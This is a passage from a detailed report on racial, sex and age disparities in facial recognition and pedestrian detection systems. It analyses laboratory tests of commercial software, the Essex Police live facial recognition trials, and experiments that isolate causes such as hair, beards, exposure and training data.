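| | FPIR at 0.8 | TPIR at 0.8 | TPIR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
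| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. Among Black people, the rate was 25 times as high for women as for men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false positives, but the program then missed 17% of searches for Black men, compared with 1% for Asian men.

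In this kind of search, a false positive can make the person whose stored photo comes up a suspect. The laboratory therefore examined who appeared at the top of the list when the person searched for had no stored photo. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of these top candidates were Black women and 4% were White men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the demographics of people police arrest, 9% were Black women and 29% were White men. It concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than the program's bias does.

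That conclusion understates the program's effect. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, Black women accounted for 1% of arrests and White men for 69%. Even with this realistic mix of searches, Black women's share of the candidates was nine times their share of the searches, while White men's share of the candidates was less than half their share of the searches. The balanced database contributes to this, because it has far more Black women, relative to White men, than a police database would.

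Idemia's program did much better on the same photos. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the lowest similarity score for two photos of the same person was 3,981, and the highest for two different people was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores gave a true-positive identification rate of 100% and a false-positive identification rate of 0% for every group.

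Idemia's group differences were also smaller than Cognitec's when the testers deliberately chose a bad threshold. At a threshold of 2,212, Idemia's overall false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 2.0%, close to Cognitec's 2.7% at a threshold of 0.8. Idemia's rates were 2.4% for Black people and 1.5% for White people, while Cognitec's were 5.5% and 0.04%.

The perfect result is limited because the laboratory found the range of error-free thresholds from the same photos it used to judge the program, and because 111 Black volunteers are too few to rule out a small miss rate. The scores also still differed between groups. At a threshold of 7,727, the program found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. Police would not need a threshold that high for good photos. But poor photos tend to lower the scores of true matches, so the gap between Black women and men could reappear at ordinary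 thresholds when police search with blurred stills.

### Live video again: Corsight

The laboratory then replayed the 2022 street video through Corsight's live software, version Apollo 4. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives these rates with the watchlist of 180,000:

| | TPIR at 55 | FPIR at 55 | FPIR at 50 | FPIR at 40 |
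|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 89.2% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4.34% |
| Asian men | 92.4% | 0.22% | 0.44% | 2.00% |
| Black women | 87.8% | 0.83% | 2.67% | 10.24% |
| Black men | 94.3% | 0.20% | 0.59% | 3.14% |
| White women | 88.8% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.24% |
| White men | 86.5% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.35% |

At the threshold of 55 that Essex Police use, the system produced seven false alerts, involving only one Asian man, one Black man and one Black woman. The group averages imply that the woman accounted for five of the seven, on about half of her walks. The rate of 0.83% for Black women therefore comes from one person, and a different sample of 60 women could easily have produced a rate of zero or one twice as high. The laboratory allowed for this in its significance tests by calculating a rate for each person before comparing groups.

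At 50 and below, the false positive rates differed significantly between groups. Black women had the highest rate and White people had almost no false positives, a pattern similar to Cognitec's. NEC's software also falsely matched Black volunteers most often at low thresholds. But these three results come from the same volunteers and largely the same custody photos, so they are not independent evidence that most programs behave this way.

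Place and day affected hit rates at least as much as ethnicity did. Corsight's TPIR ranged from 84% on Oxford Street on 7 July to 93% at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July, a significant difference. More Black volunteers attended on 28 July than on the other dates, which may have raised the average TPIR for Black volunteers. NEC's software had found 90% of volunteers on 7 July and 89% on 28 July, so a setting that was difficult for one program was not necessarily difficult for the other.

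### When is a system "equitable"?

In its NEC, Cognitec and Idemia reports, the laboratory called a system equitable if it met any one of three criteria:

- There was no variation between groups, for example because there were no false positives.
- The variation was not statistically significant.
- The variation was inconsequential for the people affected.

The second criterion is the weakest, because a trial can meet it by having too few volunteers to detect a difference between groups. In the Corsight test, the laboratory acknowledged that a threshold of 55 produced too few false alerts to reveal one, but it still classed the system as equitable at that threshold.

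At a threshold of 40, Corsight's hit rate (TPIR) was 97.4% for Black volunteers and 94.2% for White volunteers. At 55, the rates were 90.8% and 87.6%. The gap was 3.2 percentage points at both thresholds, but the variation between ethnic groups was statistically significant at 40 (p = 0.043) and not at 55 (p = 0.23), because individual hit rates varied more at the higher threshold. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 7 points for the gap at 55, which is too wide to establish that the hit rates are equal unless a seven-point gap is considered too small to matter.

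A test of all the groups together can also miss a large difference between two of them. At 55, the test across the six combinations of sex and ethnicity gave p = 0.15, but Black men had a TPIR 7.8 points higher than White men (95% interval roughly 3 to 13 points). These two groups had the highest and lowest rates, so choosing them after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence. Even after a correction for all 15 possible pairs, the difference is borderline significant.

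For the Corsight test, the laboratory combined the criteria into a single requirement that any statistically significant variation be inconsequential, so a non-significant difference still passes. The report also introduced a benchmark from police guidance that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) should be below 1 in 1,000. A significant difference is a concern if it puts one group above that limit.

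This benchmark at least relates to how often people are wrongly flagged. At a threshold of 50, the estimated FPIR for Black women is 0.27% with a watchlist of 18,000 and 0.027% with one of 1,800. The laboratory calls the higher rate inequitable and the lower one equitable. If 4,000 Black women who are not on the watchlist walk past in a day, the software would wrongly flag about eleven of them with the larger watchlist and about one with the smaller. The ratio between groups is the same in both cases, so "equitable" here means that errors are rare for every group, even if they are more common for some.

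### The Cambridge trial in Essex

Essex Police began using Corsight's software in August 2024. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that campaigners criticised the force's early equality assessment for proposing a threshold of 0.6 or above to equalise false positive rates, a figure that came from the test of NEC's software. Corsight's scores are not comparable with NEC's. The force commissioned two tests of its own system, one from the University of Cambridge and one from NPL.

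In February 2025, the Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It identified men more often than women, and Black people significantly more often than people from other ethnic groups. According to Jennings, if 100 Black and 100 White people on the watchlist passed the camera, the system would identify about ten more Black people than White people.

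NPL found no significant difference in hit rates at the same threshold. The Data Ethics Committee, which advises Essex Police, told the force not to ignore either result and suggested asking both teams to explain why their results differed, according to its minutes (Data Ethics Committee, 2025).

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Both trials found a higher hit rate for Black people than for White people, by an estimated 3.2 points in NPL's trial and about ten in the Cambridge trial in Chelmsford. Much of this difference could be due to the lower overall hit rate in Chelmsford. If scores follow a normal curve, a small shift in scores changes the hit rate most when the threshold is near the middle of the curve, where many scores lie. The shift that produced NPL's gap at a hit rate of 89% would produce a gap of about seven points at a hit rate of 50%. The Cambridge trial had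 only about 47 Black volunteers, so chance could account for the remaining three points.

The large gap between the overall hit rates is harder to explain. The NPL volunteers walked past other police forces' cameras on bright summer days, while the actors in Chelmsford passed Essex's own vans in winter. The software may also have differed. NPL names its version as Apollo 4, but Essex Police's accounts of the Cambridge trial refer only to the Corsight algorithm. The Cambridge trial is more relevant to a force deciding whether to use its own vans, because it tested the equipment in place. NPL's trial had more volunteers and allows a direct comparison with NEC's software.

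The two trials also produced different accounts of false positives. Jennings reports that the Cambridge study found no disparity in misidentifications. But Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample, and that the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If every volunteer had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time. That is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the significant differences NPL found at lower thresholds.

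### Why a higher hit rate can be unfair

A higher hit rate usually means that a system works better for a group, but a person identified from a police watchlist may be arrested. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who walked past the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black. Of two people wanted for the same offence, the Black one is more likely to be caught, although the police have equal grounds to look for both.

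The police could reply that neither person has a right to escape, and that the system's failure is missing too many White suspects, which should be fixed by raising the hit rate for White people rather than lowering it for Black people. Until that happens, enforcement falls more heavily on Black suspects. The same gap can also help people, because Essex's watchlists include missing people at risk of harm, and a missing Black child would have a better chance of being found than a missing White child.

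NPL gave this kind of gap less weight. It focused mainly on people not on the watchlist and regarded false alerts as generally more serious for them than missed identifications are for people on it. The two studies therefore differed partly in their standards of fairness.

### The pause

Essex Police stopped using the system on 26 August 2025 and have given two explanations. Jennings links the pause to three false alerts between 18 and 26 August. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) attributes it to the Cambridge results. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the data protection regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The Cambridge study came out the same month.

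The three false alerts illustrate a weakness of trials with good photos. One involved a very small image file that the system should have rejected. Another scored 55.19, barely above the threshold, and a higher threshold would have prevented it. The third scored 75.46, which almost no practical threshold would have excluded, even though NPL had seen no false alert above 61. Its watchlist photo showed a missing child from the side, whereas the photos of NPL's volunteers were taken from the front.

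Corsight adjusted the software to reduce the difference in hit rates. The system now also requires faces to be at least 60 pixels wide on camera, up from 50, and at least 100 pixels wide in watchlist photos. These limits address small and blurred images, but not large photos taken from the side.

The force kept the threshold at 55. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, had advised against going above 55, because the system would miss more offenders, or below 50 except in exceptional circumstances. He said a threshold of 51 would raise the hit rate by 1.7 points but might not be worth an increase of 0.23 points in false alarms. That increase matches NPL's results for a watchlist of 180,000. For Essex's watchlists, which average about 2,000, the same calculation gives an increase of about 0.003 points, or one more false alarm for every 39,000 people scanned. This weakens the case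 against lowering the threshold to 51, at least if the ratio between groups' false positive rates is not a concern.

Essex Police have since resumed deployments. Biometric Update reports that 22 deployments led to 353,000 attempted matches, 57 arrests and no false matches. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the adjustment narrowed the gap in hit rates, because the number of people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert is unknown. Measuring that would take another trial with volunteers.

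## Experiments that isolate a cause

Audits and trials can show that a program makes more errors on one group than another, but rarely why. In ordinary photos, skin tone, hair, make-up, lighting, pose and the source of the photo vary together, so any of them might be responsible. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) separates such causes from choices made by the people who use or test the program, such as the threshold for declaring a match and which pairs of different people to compare.

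Hair shows how hard it is to pick out one cause. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, rebuilt the set of parliamentary portraits used in *Gender Shades* and sorted the women by hair length. Among darker-skinned women, 72% had short hair, compared with 46% of lighter-skinned women. IBM's program for guessing a person's sex labelled these shares of them correctly:

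| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% |

Weighted by hair length, these figures give a gap of about 15 percentage points between the two groups. If darker-skinned women had the same mix of hair lengths as lighter-skinned women, the gap would be about 11 points, so hair length could account for part of it. But the calculation doesn't prove that short hair causes errors, because women with short hair may also differ in age, make-up or something nobody recorded.

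An experiment isolates a cause by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. Researchers have edited faces, generated artificial ones, and retrained programs on different data. They have also selected photos that match on some feature, but this gives weaker evidence because the photos may still differ in other ways.

### Changing the face

Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM tested whether skin tone itself caused the errors. They found that skin tone varied between the portraits almost entirely in brightness, not colour, so they could lighten or darken a person's skin without altering the hairstyle or the shape of the face. One method shifted the brightness by a fixed amount. A slower, more realistic method adjusted it to match the skin in other photos.

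Lightening the skin in images of 212 darker-skinned women rarely changed the program's answer. It corrected 5 errors with the simple method and 9 with the realistic one. Darkening the skin in images of 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the simple method and 2 with the realistic one.

The paper's description of the effect of skin tone as minimal is a little too strong. The program originally misclassified about 37 of the darker-skinned women, so correcting nine would remove almost a quarter of the errors. The error rate would still be about 13%, compared with 1.5% for lighter-skinned women.

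*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) objects that the experiment covered only black and white people. The portraits were also well lit. Lightening a finished photo can't restore detail that the camera didn't record, so dark skin could still cause errors in underexposed photos.

To test the effect of hair, the IBM team trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude it. One of them correctly classified 66% of darker-skinned women and 81% of lighter-skinned women. A gap can evidently arise without information about hair, but IBM's own program may still have used hair when it was visible.

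In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) generated whole faces because hair is hard to edit convincingly in a real photo. Their generator turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. People labelled 5,000 generated faces, and the researchers used the labels to work out which changes to the numbers made a face look darker-skinned, longer-haired or more feminine. They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. They kept other features as similar as possible within each set. Five people rated each face, and their view of its sex served as the ground truth. The researchers discarded unrealistic, ambiguous and young faces, which left 5,335.

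Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two sex classifiers, one on photos of celebrities and the other on a more varied collection. On real parliamentary portraits, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect, but both classifiers made more errors on women with short hair. Facial hair, make-up and age also affected the results. The researchers concluded that short hair, not dark skin, explained the pattern of errors on the real portraits.

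However, changing one feature of a generated face can unintentionally change another. In the paper's experiments, lengthening a man's hair sometimes also gave him a beard, which may be why long hair didn't lead to more errors on men. Turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had labelled. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, they would have done unusually well on dark-skinned women, which could have masked a real effect of skin tone.

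The earrings can't explain the IBM result, because that experiment used real photos. Two quite different methods therefore suggest that skin tone alone has little effect when software guesses a person's sex from a well-lit portrait. Both teams had ties to IBM or Amazon, whose products outside auditors had criticised, so it would be useful for an independent team to repeat the experiments.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the method to face matching. They generated 600 imaginary people, 100 for each combination of two sexes and three racial appearances (black, white and East Asian), and varied each person's pose, lighting, age and expression. Because the people weren't real, the ground truth had to come from human judgement. Nine people judged whether each of 48,000 pairs of images showed the same person. The researchers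 dropped the two highest and two lowest answers for each pair and averaged the other five.

All three matching programs tested made the fewest errors on white faces, but the size of the gap depended on what else varied. When the pose changed, one program did much worse on black women than on other groups, but when the lighting changed, the groups' error rates were fairly similar.

This is evidence that racial appearance affects matching, but it doesn't show which part of that appearance matters, because making a generated face look black changes its features as well as its skin. The generator could also produce a gap. If it was trained mostly on white faces, it might make black faces that differed too little from one another, and any program would confuse them more often. Human judges' ratings of how alike the pairs looked did not differ significantly between groups, which counts against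 this explanation, although a program may detect similarities that people miss.

### Hair, make-up and beards

Face-matching programs often give women both more false matches and more false non-matches than men. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, ruled out several simple explanations. The gap persisted when they used only photos with a neutral expression, a level head, or an uncovered forehead, testing each restriction separately. Leaving out photos of women in make-up raised similarity scores both for two photos of the same woman and for photos of two different women. Make-up therefore seems to cause false non-matches and prevent some false matches.

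In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the face was visible in photos from MORPH, a large collection of American mugshots, and from a collection of Asian celebrities' photos from the web. Women's photos showed less of the face on average, mainly because hair covered the ears and the sides of the face. The researchers blanked out everything outside the area of the face that women's photos usually showed. They then paired each woman's photo with the man's photo that had the most similar visible area.

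In the matched mugshots, women's false non-match rate was about the same as men's or slightly lower. The gap between women's and men's rates shrank among the Asian celebrities but didn't close. Matching on make-up as well narrowed it further.

Women still had more false matches in the mugshots. The researchers suggested that women's faces are naturally more alike than men's, as Albiero and Bowyer had proposed in *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020). To support this, they grouped faces by similarity and found that women's faces merged into clusters sooner than men's. But the similarity scores came from the matching programs, so the clusters show only that these programs give women's faces higher similarity scores, not that biology is the reason.

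Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, found that men's beards are another explanation for the gender gap in accuracy. Software detected facial hair in 70% of MORPH's photos of white men and 90% of its photos of African-American men. Two men look less alike if only one of them has a beard, or if only one is bald, so a program has an extra way to tell men apart. The researchers removed photos of bald or bearded people, then matched the remaining women and men on how hair covered the face.

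The table gives the distance between women's and men's average scores, in standard deviations, for ArcFace, a matching program that is free to download.

| | Different people, before | Different people, after | Same person, before | Same person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women and men | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| African-American women and men | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |

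These distances are easier to interpret as error rates. Suppose scores for strangers follow normal curves of equal width, and the threshold gives men a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. A distance of 0.509 would make women's rate 6.6 times as high as men's, and a distance of 0.129 would make it 1.7 times as high.

Matching on hair discarded most of the photos, so the researchers also drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size. For African-American strangers, the average distance in these subsets was 0.503, with a standard deviation of 0.019, so chance can't explain the fall to 0.129. The fall to 0.185 for white strangers is less certain, because that distance is within two standard deviations of the random average. The near-zero distances for same-person pairs are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the matched sets contained very few such pairs and the random results varied widely.

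The software also wrongly reported facial hair on 68 of 100 clean-shaven African-American men, so the photos that remained may not have been typical. Still, the result casts doubt on the biological explanation, at least for African Americans. The gap remains in practice because men in real galleries still have beards.

### Skin tone and brightness

*Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race* (Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues, 2020) tested the common assumption that dark skin explains why African Americans had more false matches than white people in MORPH. People rated the skin tone in a sample of the photos. If dark skin caused false matches, pairs of darker-skinned strangers should be more common among the highest similarity scores than among average ones, but the study found no clear evidence that they were. Skin tone ratings made from photos are unreliable,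 so the test could have missed a modest effect.

Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of the facial skin in each photo. Average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, was 139 for African-American men, 144 for African-American women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. They set the threshold to give white men a false match rate of 0.01%, then sorted pairs of photos of different people by brightness. In the table, "Middle" means the middle 70% of all photos, and "Extreme" means the brightest 5% for white people and the darkest 5% for African Americans.

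| | ArcFace, both middle | ArcFace, both extreme | Commercial program, both middle | Commercial program, both extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.010% | 0.026% | 0.010% | 0.017% |
| White women | 0.036% | 0.101% | 0.053% | 0.092% |
| African-American men | 0.037% | 0.046% | 0.003% | 0.005% |
| African-American women | 0.327% | 0.519% | 0.026% | 0.029% |

A face recognition program is more likely to match photos of two different people if both photos are too bright or both are too dark. Wu and colleagues found that brightness varies less across the skin in such photos, which gives the program less information to tell people apart. When one photo is dark and the other bright, false matches become rarer but false non-matches become more common.

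Poor exposure explains only a small part of the difference between racial groups. Even when both photos were in the middle exposure range, ArcFace falsely matched African-American women 34 times as often as white men. For the commercial program, that ratio was only 2.7, and it falsely matched African-American men less often than white men. Both programs processed the same photos, so the difference between 34 and 2.7 must come from the programs.

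Exposure seems to matter more for false non-matches. In MORPH, two photos of the same white woman tend to get a lower similarity score than two photos of the same African-American woman. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) selected pairs so that the difference in brightness between a woman's two photos was the same in both groups. This reduced the gap between the groups' average scores by 24% when they kept the 10,000 pairs per group with the smallest differences, and by 47% when they kept only 1,000.

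They also selected photos by how brightness was spread across the face, which reduced the gap by up to 58%. That figure probably overstates the effect, because they chose the types of photo after seeing which had the smallest gaps. Matching the spread of brightness directly reduced the gap by 27% to 33%. Many of the white women's photos were overexposed, and both groups' average scores rose in the matched sets.

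Krishnapriya and colleagues found something similar in 2019 when they kept only mugshots that met the standards for passport photos. This mainly removed very low scores between photos of the same person. In the Homeland Security trial, the effect of skin reflectance almost vanished with the most accurate camera system, which also suggests that better photography can reduce false non-matches.

Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the lighting for each person until the brightness of their skin is between 160 and 205, the range in which the programs told people apart best. About 60% of white people's mugshots were already in that range, compared with only about a quarter of African Americans'.

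### Changing the training data

Programs tend to do better on the kinds of faces that are common where their developers work. *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) compared programs built in East Asia with ones built in Western countries. The East Asian programs were more accurate on East Asian faces, and the Western programs were more accurate on white faces. NIST's later results for several Chinese programs fit this pattern. Differences in training data are the obvious explanation, but developers in different countries may also design and tune their programs differently.

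In *Face Recognition Performance: Role of Demographic Information* (2012), Klare, Burge and colleagues isolated the effect of training data by retraining a single program. Training it on only one racial or age group improved its accuracy on that group. But programs that required no training also did worse on women, black people and young adults, so training data can't be the only cause.

Balancing the training data, a remedy many people have proposed, hasn't reliably fixed the accuracy gap between women and men. Albiero and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they trained programs from scratch on data that was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. Equal numbers of women and men didn't produce equal accuracy. The data that was 75% female gave the most equal results, but it generally didn't give the highest accuracy for either sex. Bhatta and colleagues also tested a program trained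 on equal numbers of women and men, and its scores were not consistently more equal than ArcFace's.

Balancing training data by race has also had mixed results. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues found that training only on African faces led to smaller gaps between groups than training on a balanced set (*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, 2021). Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues trained the same network on a collection balanced across four ethnic groups and on a larger, unbalanced one (*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, 2026). They tested it on two balanced sets of photos, RFW and BFW, and compared the groups' error rates using the Gini coefficient, where 0 means the rates are equal.

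| Test set | False matches, balanced training | False matches, unbalanced training | False non-matches, balanced training | False non-matches, unbalanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| BFW | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Balanced training made false matches much more equal across demographic groups on BFW but not on RFW, and false non-matches were less equal on both. The unbalanced training set was larger, so its size may explain some of these differences.

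Balancing the number of photos doesn't guarantee that each group's photos are equally varied or good. It also does nothing about hair or poor exposure in the photos the program later has to match.

### Changing the model

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2023) ran an automated search for better network designs. They varied the design and the training settings together, and judged each candidate on its accuracy and its gap between groups. On two widely used collections of celebrity photos, the search produced networks that were more accurate and had smaller gaps than standard designs.

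A more accurate network doesn't always have more equal error rates across groups, though. When Linghu and colleagues switched from a 50-layer network to a 100-layer one, accuracy rose on both test sets, but the Gini coefficient for false matches also rose, from 0.64 to 0.88 on RFW and from 0.44 to 0.64 on BFW.

Linghu and colleagues then changed the training objective, the quantity that a network learns to minimise. The standard ArcFace objective pulls each photo towards a central point for the person it shows and away from other people's central points. They added a "contrastive" term that compares photos directly, pulling photos of the same person together and pushing photos of different people apart. In the version that worked most consistently, the term compares each photo with the ten most similar strangers from the same demographic group. These pairs are the most likely to cause false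 matches.

The table gives the Gini coefficients before and after this change, with balanced training data. VGGFace2 is a third, unbalanced test set.

| Test set and network | False matches, before | False matches, after | False non-matches, before | False non-matches, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, 50 layers | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| RFW, 100 layers | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| BFW, 50 layers | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
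| BFW, 100 layers | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| VGGFace2, 50 layers | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| VGGFace2, 100 layers | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The share of same-person pairs that the networks correctly matched rose by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, so the reductions didn't come from making them worse for everyone. False matches also became more equal when the researchers trained the smaller network on unbalanced data. The coefficient fell from 0.64 to 0.46 on RFW and from 0.82 to 0.66 on BFW.

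The false match results for RFW seem to be based on very few errors. If a test has four groups of equal size and 11 false matches, the Gini coefficient must be a multiple of 1/33. Every false match coefficient the paper reports for RFW is within 0.001 of such a multiple. If there were only 11 false matches, the fall from 0.64 to 0.58 could reflect a single one moving from one group to another. The near-halving on BFW with the larger network is more encouraging, but most of the other reductions are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Large differences between groups remained in every test.

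### Causes of false positives and false negatives

The evidence points to different causes for the two kinds of error in face matching:

| Possible cause | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hair covering the face | Some effect, hard to separate from beards | Well supported for the gap between women and men |
| Make-up | May prevent some errors between women | Supported, with a smaller effect than hair |
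| Beards and baldness | Well supported as a reason men have fewer errors, especially African-American men | Not tested separately from hair |
| Poor exposure | Real, but too small to explain most of the racial gap | Supported by matched photos and a camera trial |
| Skin tone itself | No clear evidence | Probably acts mainly through the camera |
| Training data | Supported for race, but balance is not a reliable remedy | Mixed results |
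| Network design and training objective | Supported, with reductions that vary widely between tests | Small reductions |

Operators can do more about false negatives than about false positives, because they control the camera and lighting and can ask people to move hair away from their faces. Gaps in false positives between groups persist even in good portraits, so reducing them is mostly up to the developer, or to a buyer who can choose another program.

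## Tests of pedestrian and object detectors on labelled scenes

An object detector searches a whole scene, draws a box around each thing it recognises, and gives the box a confidence score and a label such as "person". Testers compare these boxes with ones that people drew by hand.

### How testers score the boxes

A detector's box rarely matches the hand-drawn one exactly, so testers need a rule for what counts as a hit. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a measure called intersection over union, or overlap. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 60%. That is a hit under the usual 50% rule but a miss under a stricter 75% rule, even though the detector has clearly found the person.

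Recall, the share of hand-drawn boxes that get a hit, is one minus the miss rate. Average precision also takes false detections into account. The tester ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and, at each hit, calculates precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct. If a scene contains four people and the detector's ranked boxes are right, right, wrong and right, in that order, the precision at the three hits is 1, 1 and 0.75. The person it missed counts as 0, so the average precision, averaged over the four people, is 69%.

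False positives are hard to assign to a group because an object mistaken for a pedestrian, such as a postbox, has no age, sex or skin tone. Some apparent false positives are also real people whom the labellers skipped as too small or too well hidden. *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares groups only by miss rate.

A tester who reports average precision for each group has to decide which false detections to count against it. Counting all of them against every group lowers precision most for the smallest group. Suppose a detector finds 360 of 400 lighter-skinned people and 90 of 100 darker-skinned people, and also mistakes 40 lampposts for people. It has found 90% of each group, but its precision is 90% for lighter-skinned people (360 of 400 boxes) and 69% for darker-skinned people (90 of 130 boxes).

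### Skin tone and the fit of the box

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, added skin-type labels to BDD100K, a large collection of driving photos from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They sorted people by Fitzpatrick type into the same "lighter" and "darker" groups as *Gender Shades*. They first tried to label everyone, but even a single labeller labelled the same figure differently on different occasions, largely because many figures were tiny, so they kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, or about 70 by 143.

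Paid online workers labelled the skin tone of people in BDD100K's large training set. At least two of three workers agreed on the label for 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. The researchers labelled the small validation set themselves, which gave 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. They then ran eight detectors on both sets. The detectors had been trained on COCO, a collection of general photos, so both sets were new to them. The table gives average precision across the eight detectors.

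| Photos | 50% overlap, lighter | 50% overlap, darker | 75% overlap, lighter | 75% overlap, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set, everyone | 92.0% | 91.4% | 67.1% | 55.9% |
| Validation set, unobstructed people | 94.9% | 94.8% | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Training set, everyone | 90.7% | 93.2% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Training set, unobstructed people | 94.6% | 95.1% | 68.6% | 65.1% |

On the validation set, which produced the paper's main finding, all eight detectors did worse on darker-skinned people at 75% overlap, by 11 points on average. At 50% overlap the gap almost disappeared. The detectors detected both groups about equally well, but their boxes fitted darker-skinned people less closely. A loose box can put a person in slightly the wrong place, which may matter when a car has to estimate their position.

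Leaving out people who were partly hidden did not shrink the gap. Night-time photos did not explain it either. The researchers tested this with a detector trained on BDD100K itself, which had a gap of 5.5 points in daylight. At night it did better on darker-skinned people, but the night photos showed only 15 of them. The size limit makes it unlikely that tiny figures caused the gap, though people above the limit could still differ in size.

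The gap is much less clear in the training set, which has seven times as many people. At 75% overlap it vanished, and leaving out partly hidden people restored only 3.5 points of it. Wilson and colleagues calculated that, with 100 darker-skinned people, their validation figure for that group could be wrong by up to 17 points. The 11-point gap may therefore be due in large part to chance, and 3.5 points is the better estimate.

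Even that small gap may partly reflect how people drew the boxes. In BDD100K, a person's box often includes an umbrella or suitcase, whereas COCO labels these objects separately. A detector trained on COCO can therefore fail the 75% rule by leaving a man's suitcase out of his box. If one group carried more luggage, the detector would score lower on that group. For one detector design, the validation gap was 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K.

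The researchers also tried to reduce the gap by making darker-skinned people count three times as much in training. Average precision at 75% overlap rose for both groups, from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people and from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people. The gap narrowed by about one point, which is less than the variation between training runs.

### Children and women

Differences by age are much better established. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled the people in a set of city photos by apparent sex and age, and used published results to compare how often 33 detection methods missed each group. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults, by an average of 7 percentage points. Across all 33 methods, the gap was 4 points. Of the 33 methods, 24 missed women more often than men, but the average difference was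 1 point and was not statistically significant.

Only about 41 of the 589 labelled boxes in the photos (7%) showed children. Brandão tested significance by treating each method as a separate case (p = 0.043 for age). The result shows that the methods tended to agree, but they were all tested on the same 41 or so children, so it can't show that they would do as badly on other children. Only two of the methods were deep neural networks, the kind that dominates today, and these had the largest age gap, at 11 points.

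The most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it still detected more children than the second most accurate method did. If a carmaker chose a detector only because its miss rates for children and adults were close, its cars could therefore hit more children.

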